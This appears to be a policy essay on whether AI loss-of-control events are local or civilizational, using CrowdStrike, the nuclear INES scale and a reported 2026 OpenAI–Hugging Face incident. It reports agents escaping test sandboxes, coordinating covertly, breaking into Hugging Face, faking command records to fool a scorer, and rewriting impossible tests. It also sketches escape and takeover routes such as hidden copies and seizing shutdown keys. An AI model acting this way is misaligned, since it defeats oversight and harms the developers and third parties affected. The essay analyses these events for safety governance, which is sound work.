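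*CrowdStrike's Impact on the Fortune 500*, an analysis by the insurer Parametrix, estimates the direct losses of the largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion. That loss scores 66 on Apollo's formula, above the threshold for Bounded loss of control. A breadth test with a threshold near $1 billion would class an AI failure of this size as civilizational.

Yet people could repair the damage. Tully and colleagues explain that the work was slow because someone needed direct access to each crashed machine. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that by 29 July, about 99 per cent as many Windows sensors were online as before the update. The number normally varies by about 1 per cent from week to week, so the recovery was close to complete.

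The outage also looks huge or tiny depending on what people count. It hit less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines, and Fortune (2024) cites an estimate that it affected fewer than 1 per cent of the world's companies with cyber insurance. But it disrupted a third of the hospitals that Tully and colleagues examined. Axios' *Fortune 500 lost an estimated $5.4B in CrowdStrike outage* (2024) reports that it also disrupted one in four Fortune 500 companies, including every airline among them.

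One advantage of breadth is that it can be measured early. Microsoft published its count of affected machines the day after the outage, and Parametrix estimated losses within a week, while the hospital figures took a year.

A supporter of breadth could raise the threshold to, say, half the world's population. The CrowdStrike outage would then count as local. But if a faulty AI assistant locked five billion people out of their phones for an afternoon before its maker withdrew it, that would still wrongly count as civilizational.

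The opposite mistake is more dangerous. An AI system could copy itself from a laboratory to a few dozen rented servers and do nothing visible for a year. If nobody found it, it might later take over so much of the world's infrastructure that people could never remove it. The last good chance to stop it may have passed in the first week, when any measure of breadth would have been close to zero because the event had harmed nobody and involved a single company.

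Breadth would work better if it measured how much control people have lost rather than how much harm they have suffered. The irreversibility proposal already needs a similar measure to distinguish a permanent loss on one island from a permanent loss for humanity. But nobody has a ready way to measure lost control, so this version of breadth lacks the convenience that made the original attractive.

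### What counts as one system?

The number of systems in an event depends on what counts as one system. In a hypothetical case, three hospital groups rent the same AI model from one developer. The model is essentially a large file of numbers, and one copy loaded onto computers can serve many agents at once. Twenty loaded copies serve 1,200 agents, 400 in each group. One morning, all the agents start ignoring orders to stop.

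| Unit | Count |
|---|---|
| Models | 1 |
| Organisations using the agents | 3 |
| Loaded copies of the model | 20 |
| Running agents | 1,200 |

If an event became civilizational at 100 systems, this one would qualify only if each agent counted as a system. The number of agents can also change from minute to minute, because agents can start other agents for small tasks and then close them. None of this affects how hard the problem is to fix, because the developer can stop all 1,200 agents by shutting down the 20 copies.

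Perhaps for this reason, the main definitions of loss of control don't use the number of systems as a threshold. In the wordings that Stix and colleagues compare, the European Code refers to "a model" and the 2025 safety report to "one or more" systems, so both cover loss of control over a single system.

Where a system runs and what depends on it usually matter more than how many systems there are. Microsoft said the CrowdStrike outage had wide effects because CrowdStrike's customers run many critical services. One AI system that schedules a continent's power stations could do far more damage than ten thousand agents that write product descriptions. A single agent that can edit the training code for its developer's next model might influence every copy of that model. A test based on the number of systems would rank both cases below a harmless fault in many copies of a shopping assistant.

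People can quickly count the systems a developer is running if it keeps good records. After an escape, they can count only the copies they have found, but the undetected copies matter more.

A more useful measure is the number of separate places where people have to act to regain control. For the hospital agents, it is one. Two hidden copies in different countries might need two long searches, even though two is far fewer than 1,200. CrowdStrike could withdraw its faulty file centrally, which protected machines that had not yet loaded it, but the millions that had already crashed each needed a separate repair.

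### The trouble with a clock

Duration seems the easiest of the three to measure, but people first have to agree on when an incident starts and ends. The CrowdStrike outage lasted 78 minutes if it ended when the company withdrew the file, and about ten days if it ended when nearly all the sensors were back. Of the hospital services whose recovery Tully and colleagues timed, 58 per cent were back within six hours and 8 per cent were out for more than two days.

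None of the definitions of loss of control compared earlier sets a minimum duration. Even Apollo's persistence measures difficulty rather than time. Stix and colleagues do expect harder cases to last longer, because the usual obstacles (missing technical knowledge, scarce resources and failures to coordinate) take time to overcome.

Duration is also different from how quickly people lose control. The STAMP/STPA paper notes that this might happen in an instant or over many years, but either kind of loss could then last a day or permanently.

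A loss of control can last for years and still be trivial. A professor might retire and leave an agent playing chess against itself on a university server, with nobody left who knows the password. If a technician unplugged the server eleven years later, the agent would have spent that time outside anyone's control, but there would have been no need to direct it.

A short event can be irreversible. Imagine that an agent with high-level access to the world's largest data centres spends ten minutes replacing the keys that let people shut down the AI systems there, then goes back to its normal work. People may never again be able to stop those systems.

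Duration could reasonably be measured by how long people are without control rather than by how long the agent misbehaves. The stolen keys would then eventually count as a very long event. But with a threshold of one year, a permanent takeover would count as local for its first year, and by the time the label changed it would be of little use. Because an irreversible loss of control is one that never ends, this measure is also very close to the irreversibility test it was meant to replace.

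### How nuclear regulators grade accidents

The nuclear industry has graded accidents for decades without considering whether the damage is permanent. It uses the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES), which experts convened by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency developed in 1990. The scale has seven levels, each about ten times as severe as the one below. Almost 80 countries have appointed officers to apply it, according to the IAEA.

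The IAEA's *INES The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale User's Manual* (2009) tells these officers to consider three kinds of effect:

- **People and the environment.** For smaller events, officers look at the radiation doses people received. For serious accidents they can use the amount of radioactive material released.
- **Barriers and controls inside the facility.** A reactor core might melt, for example, while the containment building keeps the radioactive material in.
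- **Defence in depth.** This is the practice of having several layers of safeguards, so that if some fail, others still prevent harm.

An event receives the highest of its three grades. A single death from radiation is rated Level 4, the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island Level 5, and Chernobyl Level 7. An event in which safeguards failed but nothing else happened can reach Level 3 at most.

Leaving permanence out lets officers grade an accident from the amount of material released, without having to predict whether anyone will ever live in the contaminated towns again. It also keeps the grade from depending on how well the emergency services performed. The manual favors releases over doses for serious accidents because a prompt evacuation can keep doses low even when the accident was grave. A grade based on recoverability would depend heavily on what a society had prepared.

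INES also rates near misses. If officers looked only at harm, most failures of nuclear safeguards would score zero. A scale based only on harm would also miss failures of AI safeguards, which can weaken long before anyone loses control. The STAMP/STPA paper describes how organisations grow complacent when nothing goes wrong, until an event exposes several weaknesses at once. An AI scale modelled on INES could record the ignored order and the shared database in the Replit case, even though SaaStr got its data back.

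The March 2011 Fukushima accident shows that grading can still be slow. The IAEA's *The Use of the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES)* (2014) reconstructs what officials could have concluded in the first days. They knew that the reactors had lost cooling, which meant Level 3 for defence in depth. They didn't know whether the cores had melted, which could have raised the rating as high as Level 5, or how much material had escaped, which could have raised it as high as Level 7. The IAEA suggests that officials in this situation describe the event as "at least Level 3". AI incident reports could use the same wording, since investigators can often establish an incident's minimum severity long before they know its full extent.

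After an explosion at one of the Fukushima reactors, France's nuclear regulator argued for a rating of Level 5 or 6, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Was Fukushima Rated Correctly on INES?*. Japan rated three of the reactors at Level 5 each on 18 March 2011, then raised the accident's rating to Level 7 on 12 April. Physics Today's *Japan raises nuclear crisis level to 7* (2011) reported that the change was prompted by new data on the release, not by any change at the plant. Even at Level 7, the release was about a tenth of Chernobyl's, according to METI's *INES (the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale) Rating on the Events* (2011), a Japanese government briefing.

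Japan also switched to rating the accidents at the three reactors as a single event, based on their total release (IAEA, 2011). Under the IAEA's later guidance, officials still do this when material escapes the site, but rate each reactor separately when it doesn't. This is more sensible than any fixed rule about the number of systems, because the unit depends on whether the public faces one combined threat or several contained ones.

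The two IAEA documents differ on how to set a provisional grade. Under the 2009 manual, officials are expected to base it on what has happened so far if a large release is possible but has not occurred. The 2014 guidance recommends their best judgement of the final outcome, partly because the public loses trust when a grade keeps rising. An AI scale would face the same choice. The system hiding on a few dozen servers would sit near the bottom if it were graded on events so far. Grading the likely outcome might put it at the top, but only if someone judged that people would be unable to stop it, so the grade would again depend on recoverability.

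That question can stay open in INES because officials don't use the ratings to decide what to do. The IAEA describes them as retrospective and warns against basing emergency action on them. Planners would act on the line between local and civilizational loss of control, so it has to meet a stricter standard.

INES also excludes malicious acts, and an AI system might try to hide the extent of an incident, which a damaged reactor does not do. Lost control has no standard unit of measurement, as radioactive releases do. The cap on near misses would also be awkward for AI. If every safeguard but one failed and humanity narrowly kept control, an AI version of INES would rate the event only Level 3, a "serious incident", even though few warnings could be more important.

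### Substitutes for irreversibility, or evidence of it?

Breadth, number of systems and duration are more useful as evidence that an event may be irreversible than as replacements for the irreversibility test. Duration is probably the best evidence of the three. If people keep trying to regain control and keep failing, they have more and more reason to suspect that they can't.

A simple calculation shows how this works. Suppose that 1 in 100 runaway systems is impossible to stop, and that people have a 50 per cent chance each week of stopping any of the others. If a system is still running after *n* weeks, the probability that it is unstoppable is:

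0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.5ⁿ)

Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that an escaped system can't be stopped, and that if it can be, people have a 50 per cent chance of stopping it each week. If they haven't succeeded after four weeks, the probability that it can't be stopped rises to 14 per cent, and after ten weeks to 91 per cent. But the result depends on how quickly people normally stop the systems that can be stopped. If the weekly chance is 5 per cent instead of 50, ten weeks of failure raise the probability only from 1 per cent to about 2 per cent. Nobody has the data to choose between these weekly figures for a serious escape, so a long duration is a reason to worry more, but we can't say how much more.

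Breadth can make recovery harder or easier. A wide event leaves fewer unaffected people to help and may require repairs in millions of places, but it also attracts attention. During the CrowdStrike outage, Microsoft assigned hundreds of engineers to help customers and worked with its competitors Google and Amazon. A fault at one small company would not have brought such a response. Breadth is most worrying when it removes the people and tools needed for repair, as it would if the same AI system ran both the power grid and the communications engineers use to restore power.

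The number of systems is evidence of irreversibility mainly when the copies are independent. Each extra copy that can survive alone and restart the others makes removal harder, but extra agents that all depend on the same developer's computers barely affect how hard removal is.

The table below compares the four criteria. A false positive is a local event that a criterion classes as civilizational, and a false negative is a civilizational event that it classes as local.

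| Criterion | Can people measure it? | When? | Typical false positive | Typical false negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth | Yes, but the result depends on whether they count people, firms, machines or money | Roughly within days | A worldwide outage that engineers can repair | An escaped system that has not yet harmed anyone |
| Number of systems | Yes for systems on known computers, no for hidden copies | Quickly, if the developer keeps good records | Thousands of agents that one developer can switch off | One system with control of critical infrastructure |
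| Duration | Yes, once they agree when the loss began and what would end it | Continuously, but the total is known only at the end | A forgotten agent that plays chess for eleven years | A permanent takeover in its first week |
| Irreversibility | Only by judging whether a feasible way back exists | Recovery proves that a loss was reversible, while permanence remains a forecast | A weak program that nobody can ever delete | A worldwide loss of control that ends after fifty years |

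## How do the four criteria classify the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026?

Irreversibility and breadth both classify the July 2026 incident as a local loss of control. Number of systems and duration could classify it as either local or civilizational, depending on what people count as one system and when they start measuring.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated test environments and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. On 26 August, OpenAI published a long technical report and a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The same day, two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, published an outside account with the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Their *Brief independent investigation of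 agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what the agents did and what they wrote while doing it.

### From a stray note to a break-in

The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known weakness, which the agent must use to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag". OpenAI ran the test without some of the safeguards on its public products, to measure what the models could do at full strength. There were 198 tasks, out of 898, that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and the test's makers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the programs are impossible to break into in the required way.

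Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. About 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents got past their restrictions and used a shared internal service as a message board. By Wijk and colleagues' count, roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another sent over 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

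The agents gained nothing from attacking Hugging Face. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. But they had read the published paper on ExploitGym and took it to mean that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained the flag. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the agents could have submitted their calculated flags on the first night.

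The main events, with dates in UTC, were these:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During a training run, an agent leaves a note asking other agents for a missing file. |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet. Around this time an OpenAI team notices some of the messages and some of the internet access. |
| 26 June | Agents gain administrator access to the shared service. |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the agents' activity. They decide not to stop the test. |
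| 4–6 July | Heavy use by agents crashes the service. OpenAI takes it offline and rebuilds it. |
| 7 July | Testing resumes. |
| 8 July | Agents are back on the internet and have a new message board. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces a break-in. |
| 19 July | Agents gain administrator access to a group of OpenAI's own research computers. A security alert leads OpenAI to start stopping the test. |
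| 20–21 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the Hugging Face break-in and says so publicly. |

### The recovery that lasted two days

On 6 July OpenAI seemed to have regained control. After finding an unauthorised administrator account, its responders took the service offline, withdrew the agents' passwords and access keys, blocked the route the agents had used, and had a rebuilt version running by 01:16 UTC. Three attempts to reach the internet through the new version failed later that day, which would have suggested that the repair had worked.

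The rebuild also erased the message board as a side effect. According to OpenAI's technical report, the leaders of the response did not know the board existed or understand what the agents' communication meant, although one team had seen messages in late May and on-call staff had traced activity to the board on 27 June. The company therefore approved more testing without investigating the behaviour that caused the crash.

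Agents reached an outside website at 00:06 UTC on 8 July, less than 47 hours after the rebuilt service came online. By that afternoon they were exchanging messages again by a new method, and the board they used for the attack opened at about 23:00. The agent that started it hadn't seen the smaller board that others had started a few hours earlier. Since at least two agents had much the same idea independently, deleting any one board was unlikely to achieve much.

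OpenAI had restored the service and contained the agents for about two days, but part of the cause remained in the model and would start the trouble again. OpenAI reports that the agents behind the new board ran on a model it had trained during the weeks when earlier agents had a message board and internet access. Its later review found that training had rewarded some agents for improvising ways to communicate. Rebuilding the server did not change what the model had already learned.

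A second apparent ending came a week later, at about 01:30 on 12 July, when many of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped running at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably killed them, but do not know what it was. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July, which ended the attack before OpenAI had noticed it.

On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found access material that the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access to the shared service. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, says in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ajeya Cotra* that the new agents also seem to have finished a project the earlier ones had failed at, by replacing the test's impossible programs with ones they could solve. *The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations* (Patel, 2026) describes three secret AI civilizations,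 each of which rose from the ashes of the one before. That wording is too grand for the events, but later agents did build on what earlier ones had left. Stopping the agents wasn't enough because their notes and stolen keys remained, and even a different model could use them.

### What OpenAI stopped and what stayed lost

The alert that finally led to a response came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and responders began stopping the test at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool, and created another administrator account.

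Over the following hours, the responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, and disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages. On 20 July OpenAI blocked all runs of ExploitGym, cut most of the test environment's outside connections and continued rebuilding the computers that agents had taken over. By 23 July staff reported that they had shut down everything running on the research model's family and locked away its weights, the files of numbers that make up a model. On 29 July they shut down one version they had missed.

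OpenAI quarantined the models rather than deleting them, moving the saved versions to restricted storage and removing the copies from their original locations. The recovery also disrupted OpenAI's other work. The company paused some training, moved staff to security work, and still had its largest planned training run on hold in late August.

Some of the damage is permanent. The agents downloaded four private code repositories from Hugging Face and a 731-megabyte file from a user's account, and put parts of other private data in public datasets. People can delete the known copies, but they can't undo the disclosure to anyone who has already downloaded the data.

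The exposed credentials are a milder case because their owners can replace them, after which the stolen ones stop working. Hugging Face had already replaced two when OpenAI contacted it on 20 July. But replacing a credential doesn't undo anything someone has already done with it. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data or its products.

### Four measures of one incident

| Criterion | Measurement | Classification |
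|---|---|---|
| Irreversibility | OpenAI regained control of the agents between 19 and 29 July | Local |
| Breadth | Two companies, plus accounts at two other services | Local |
| Number of systems | 3 models, or about 1,200 agents | Local if each model is a system; civilizational if each agent is one and the threshold is 100 |
| Duration | Between 5½ hours and 68 days | Local or civilizational under a one-month threshold, depending on when the clock starts |

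The loss of control was reversible because OpenAI could still switch off the computers the agents depended on. The lost data doesn't change the classification, because the test applies to control. The incident also didn't weaken the ability of governments or other companies to decide what AI systems may do. But anyone who declared control regained on 6 July would have been proved wrong within two days, and anyone who did so on 14 July within a week. "Local" was the right label on both dates, even though the recovery that seemed to justify it had not happened yet.

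The breadth criterion leads to the same classification more easily. The agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, compared with 8.5 million machines affected by the CrowdStrike outage. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a customer of the cloud company Modal and a user of another, unnamed service were also affected. The reach was small partly by luck. On 13 July, agents altered one of Hugging Face's private code repositories and opened a proposal to change the company's software. The change was never released, but if a harmful one had been, it could have spread to a great many of the company's users.

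The answers differ most on the number of systems. If each agent counted as a system, a threshold of 100 would make this a civilizational event, although OpenAI could stop all 1,200 by ending one set of tests. Still, Wijk and colleagues judge that the group reached milestones that agents of similar ability, working alone, probably could not have reached even with very long runs. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own attempts, because the results would help the others. A large number of cooperating agents is therefore a sign of danger, but in this case it was almost no help in judging whether people could regain control.

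Duration depends on the starting point. OpenAI began stopping the agents 68 days after the first message, 11 days after the new board appeared and five and a half hours after the alert. Only the last figure measures how long people tried to regain control, because for most of the 68 days nobody in charge understood what was going on.

The incident's long duration was evidence of poor detection and should not be treated as evidence of irreversibility. OpenAI began shutting the agents down on the day it made its first serious attempt. The earlier calculation, which assumes a 50 per cent weekly chance of success, should therefore include only weeks in which someone tried to stop them. Counting the nine full weeks after 12 May as nine failed attempts would wrongly raise the probability that these agents were unstoppable from 1 per cent to 84 per cent.

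### What the outside investigators could not check

The claim that OpenAI regained control rests largely on OpenAI's own account. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company had asked for an analysis of 7 to 13 July only. The formal window opened on 26 June, but nearly all the data came from that week. The analysis excluded the agents' later move into OpenAI's own research computers, the extent of the security damage and the quality of the company's repairs. These subjects bear most directly on recoverability. OpenAI did have outside advisers on them, including CrowdStrike, which it had hired.

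Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* quotes Patel as saying that the public evidence doesn't exclude a worse outcome. After 12 July, agents might have set up hidden copies inside OpenAI that survived the clean-up, or copied their own weights elsewhere. Patel doubts that they did, because the effects would be obvious by now. That is a good argument against a copy that is actively attacking things, but a weaker one against a copy that nobody is running. OpenAI reports that it removed all the footholds it knew of, and no company could truthfully report more than that.

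The records are not fully reliable. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts Wijk and colleagues examined, agents ran one command but made it appear that they had run another. All the cases the researchers found were small, obvious tests, but they could not rule out subtler ones. OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its scorers and monitors ultimately receive. Both findings could be true if they concern different logs.

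The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. That was too much to read in the time, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, do most of the reading. They did not notice it lying, but were not confident that they would have caught a lie. Lemkin had a similar problem with the Replit agent a year earlier.

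OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the investigators' report. The investigators state that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions apart from the cuts they point out. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

### A warning shot, or halfway to a takeover?

OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" for itself and for the world, but its summary is less clear about whether people lost control. OpenAI warns that today's models make loss-of-control incidents possible, but also refers to a future "level of capability that could allow for real loss of control". This suggests that it doesn't count the July incident as real loss of control. The incident clearly involved loss of control under the European Code's definition, since for weeks nobody could reliably direct the agents, but it probably didn't under the 2026 safety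 report's definition, because somebody could always have switched them off.

Cotra (2026) went much further in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. She wrote that, starting from the known cases of AI models cheating on tests six months earlier, the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". This was her personal view, not METR's.

The figure is an impression of distance, not a probability, so it doesn't mean that a takeover is more likely than not. Platformer quotes a longer version of the passage, in which Cotra describes what she thinks the remaining distance involves. Another jump of the same size in the agents' numbers, cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness could lead them to keep a hidden group of agents running inside an AI company. She expects the most advanced agents to be capable of this within six months, or by about the end of February 2027. The hidden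 group could then draw in newer and more capable models, weaken the company's monitoring, and gradually gain control over how the company builds its next systems.

Her reasoning is more useful than her percentage. The halfway figure depends on an estimate of where the end lies, and nobody has seen a takeover. Her reasoning identifies a specific change to watch for, which is agents becoming able to survive an attempt to remove them. The July agents could not do that once OpenAI was properly trying. If later agents can, an incident that looks just as small from outside would count as irreversible.

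Kapoor and Narayanan draw almost the opposite lesson. They expect AI to improve gradually enough for its dangers to show up while they are small, and they count the incident as support. They argue that the behaviour became public while such agents were "still far from causing serious harm and incompetent at hiding their traces". They see the incident mainly as a security failure that known methods of controlling agents would have prevented. They also admit that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions and paid too little attention to risks during testing.

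OpenAI's figures support the view that the break-in at Hugging Face was preventable. In a later experiment, giving a model the instructions and software of the public ChatGPT cut its tendency to break into infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI also estimates that its current system for monitoring agents' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. But an alert only helps if someone acts on it, and the staff who received one on 27 June let the test continue.

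Their point about hiding is weaker. Wijk and colleagues found that when agents wrote about falsifying their transcripts, they always aimed to fool the automated scorer, never people. The agents left tens of thousands of messages where anyone at OpenAI with access could have read them. How easily they were traced afterwards shows that they made little effort to hide from people, but we can't infer much from it about how well they would have hidden if they had tried. Even so, OpenAI didn't act until 68 days after the first message.

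Clark (2026), in *Import AI 471*, a newsletter by a co-founder of Anthropic, found the agents' communication with one another and apparent selflessness the most frightening features. At the height of the attack, over 90 per cent of the agents active on the board joined in. A few refused, and some took steps to stop others from copying private data, but none told a human. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, objects that talk of "rogue" agents treats software as if it were human and obscures more important issues. This is a fair objection to the word, but it doesn't affect the classification, which depends on whether people could stop the agents, not on whether the agents had motives.

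### The September failure

OpenAI tightened its security after July, but on 20 September 2026 another of its agents, in a training run that should have had no live internet access, found a gap in the restrictions and reached a public chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company's admission that its safety case, the written argument that the training was safe, rested on the assumptions that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect it if it did.

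Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes. The automatic shutdown then failed, as TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) also reports, and the model ran for about two and a half more hours. OpenAI stopped the run and then paused all training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, its second pause in two months. Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (2026) reports that the upgrades made after the Hugging Face attack were insufficient. According to IANS, OpenAI planned to keep the pause until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had tested the system further.

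The September escape involved one agent for less than three hours, so all four criteria would class it as local, even if each agent is counted as a system. OpenAI had cut the time it took to notice a problem from weeks in July to minutes, but stopping the model after that still took hours.

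## Does the line hold when control is lost gradually?

Irreversibility can still distinguish a permanent loss of control from a recoverable one when the loss is gradual, but people may not be able to tell when it became permanent. In OpenAI's July and September incidents, staff had particular agents to stop and began stopping them at a particular moment. In gradual disempowerment, people lose influence bit by bit as AI takes over more of their work, so there may be no particular agents to stop and no clear moment when people begin to intervene.

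### How obedient AI could disempower people

Kulveit and colleagues start by observing that economies, cultures and states serve human interests fairly well, although nothing guarantees this. One reason they do is that people deliberately steer them, for example by voting or choosing what to buy. Another is that these systems depend on people to function. A factory has to offer wages that workers will accept, and a dictator needs soldiers who will follow orders.

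The rest of the argument goes roughly like this:

1. AI becomes cheaper or better than people at more and more kinds of work, including management. Organisations that adopt it outcompete those that don't.
2. People lose their wages and their part in economic decisions. They also lose the bargaining power that came from being needed.
3. AI produces more of what people read and watch. Until now, a culture that stopped people from working or surviving would have died out with them, but AI could keep such a culture going.
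4. States come to rely on AI for revenue, administration and security. *Position*, a version of the argument for the 2025 machine-learning conference ICML, points out that a state living on taxes from AI profits has little incentive to represent its citizens.
5. Each loss makes the others worse. Companies can use their wealth to shape laws, and states can use AI to shape opinion, which makes it harder for people to organise against either.

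This can happen even if every AI system does exactly what its employer asks, whether it works as an accountant, a recruiter or a tax inspector. *Position* therefore concludes that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent it.

### How good is the case for irreversibility?

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the process *could* lead to permanent disempowerment. *Position* is firmer and says the disempowerment "would be global and permanent".

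The best support for either wording is that people's usual ways of regaining power depend on leverage they would have lost. A strike works because the employer needs the strikers, and refusing to pay tax works because the state needs the money. Revolution might also fail, because Kulveit and colleagues expect AI-equipped security forces to stop it.

Feedback between the steps can make the loss of influence larger without making it total. Suppose people lose 10 per cent of their influence, and each percentage point lost leads to the loss of another half a point. The losses are 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, which add up to 20 per cent. After the same first loss, the total would reach 100 per cent only if each point lost led to the loss of at least another nine-tenths of a point. Kulveit and colleagues make a plausible case that the losses reinforce one another, but they don't estimate how strongly.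 They show that recovery would get harder, but not that it would become impossible.

### What is there to classify?

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) notes that no single agent or defining event causes a gradual loss of control. This is a problem for any scheme that classifies incidents. There is no obvious point from which to measure duration, and counting the systems involved would mean counting nearly every AI system in use. The irreversibility test is whether people can regain control after an event, but a gradual loss of control may not involve a distinct event.

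*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes decisive catastrophes from accumulative ones. A decisive catastrophe is a sudden event of overwhelming impact, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. In an accumulative catastrophe, smaller harms, usually called ethical or social risks, build up until they pass critical thresholds. Kasirzadeh contrasts the accumulative kind with Ord's view that a true existential catastrophe must be "the decisive moment of human history". A gradual loss of control might still meet Ord's condition if one step removed the last chance of recovery, even if nobody noticed at the time.

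*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) summarises Kasirzadeh's main scenario, in which manipulation, digital and biological threats, surveillance, economic disruption and violations of rights strain society, slowly converge and set off an irreversible collapse. Officials could put a date on the collapse, but the date might mislead them about its cause. Suppose a cyberattack closes a country's banks for a week. Most countries would recover, but one where people no longer trust the government, the news or their own records might not. An investigator who looked only at the attack would blame a permanent loss on an event from which most countries would have recovered.

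Kulveit and colleagues' version doesn't need even a final shock.

### Ten reversible steps at a tax office

Steps that are each reversible can add up to a change that people can't reverse in time. Suppose a tax office has ten tasks, such as checking returns and valuing houses. Each task takes 30 trained people, so the office employs 300, and every employee can do every task. Each year it hands one task to an AI agent, keeps three of the 30 people to check the agent's work, and lets the other 27 go. After ten years it has 30 employees, just enough to take back any one task if they leave the other nine agents unchecked.

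To take back all ten tasks, the office would need 300 trained people again. If each trained employee can teach two recruits in two years, the trained staff can triple every two years while the agents keep doing the work.

| Tasks delegated | Trained staff left | After 2 years of training | After 4 years of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 111 | 333 | 999 |
| 8 | 84 | 252 | 756 |
| 9 | 57 | 171 | 513 |
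| 10 | 30 | 90 | 270 |

If the office must be able to take everything back within two years, it loses that ability with the eighth delegation. If the limit is four years, it loses the ability with the tenth, and if the limit is six years, it never does. The eighth delegation looks no different from the seventh, and the manager who approves it can truthfully promise that the office could cancel that delegation.

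Once the last 30 employees retire, nobody in the office can teach the job if their successors have only ever checked an agent's work. The office could still borrow experts from another country or ask the agents to teach its recruits. The loss becomes much harder to reverse if other countries have also lost their experts and the agents teach the work wrongly in ways that nobody can detect. It may also last because no government will pay for 270 extra people to do work that the agents already do.

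### Recoverable accident or permanent loss?

Gruetzemacher classes gradual disempowerment as a recoverable accident, but doesn't argue against Kulveit and colleagues' view that it could be permanent. The scheme includes accidents only among the recoverable scenarios, so a loss of control without an adversary counts as recoverable more or less by default.

The paper's general reason for treating accidents as manageable is that their dynamics stop once people disconnect the systems involved. But at the tax office, disconnecting the agents would mostly stop tax collection.

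The two papers may be describing different stages of the same process. Gruetzemacher's "impossible" category includes the complete marginalisation of humanity, which is close to where Kulveit and colleagues think the process could end. A society can take back a few delegated tasks with some difficulty, but it might not be able to if it has delegated nearly everything. Giving the whole process one label is a mistake because it could start in one category and finish in the other.

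### Would people let it happen?

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson, who studies risks from advanced AI, doubts that everyone would lose power. He argues that when wages disappear, income will go to the owners of capital, who are human, and that governments can tax whatever AI systems earn. He thinks it more likely that a small number of people would hold most of the power. He guesses that scenarios in which all humans lose power despite well-aligned AI are about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

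Kulveit replied below the post that ownership is only as secure as the state that enforces it, and that nominal ownership may bring little control. His Majesty's Revenue and Customs still collects British taxes in the king's name, but the king has little say in how the government spends them. Another commenter objected that British kings did not lose their powers quietly and gradually. Charles I was beheaded, and Parliament's supporters overthrew James II. On that reading, the kings' loss of power looks more like an ordinary takeover than a gradual one.

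A third commenter argued that people who lose their savings can get by if they can still work, but a pensioner who loses a pension may starve. If nobody's work is worth anything, everyone is in the pensioner's position, and a single theft or bad law could do damage that people can't recover from by working.

Davidson also argues that people can respond to a gradual problem as it emerges, because they would have time to understand it, strong reasons to fix it, and capable AI to help. This is probably the best argument for calling the process recoverable. But Davidson sketches how the response could fail. People might come to prefer AI that flatters them and plays down the danger. Governments might want to make a deal but be unable to check each other's AI systems without exposing secrets. Davidson found this story "more convincing than I expected", though still less worrying than a deliberate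 seizure of power.

The two also disagree about how well-behaved the AI would be. Davidson thinks the argument is most distinctive if AI stays somewhat misaligned for years without becoming hostile. He doubts it would stay that way with millions of AI systems working on alignment. Kulveit answers that the argument doesn't need misalignment in the ordinary sense, because AI that faithfully serves a ministry or company may put the institution's interests ahead of those of the people nominally in charge.

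If Davidson is right about concentration, whether the loss of control is reversible depends on who is trying to reverse it. A few dozen executives and officials could hand control back, but billions of other people could not take it back themselves. The standard suggested earlier was the joint ability of governments and publics to decide what AI may do. By that standard, the publics would still have lost their part in the decision.

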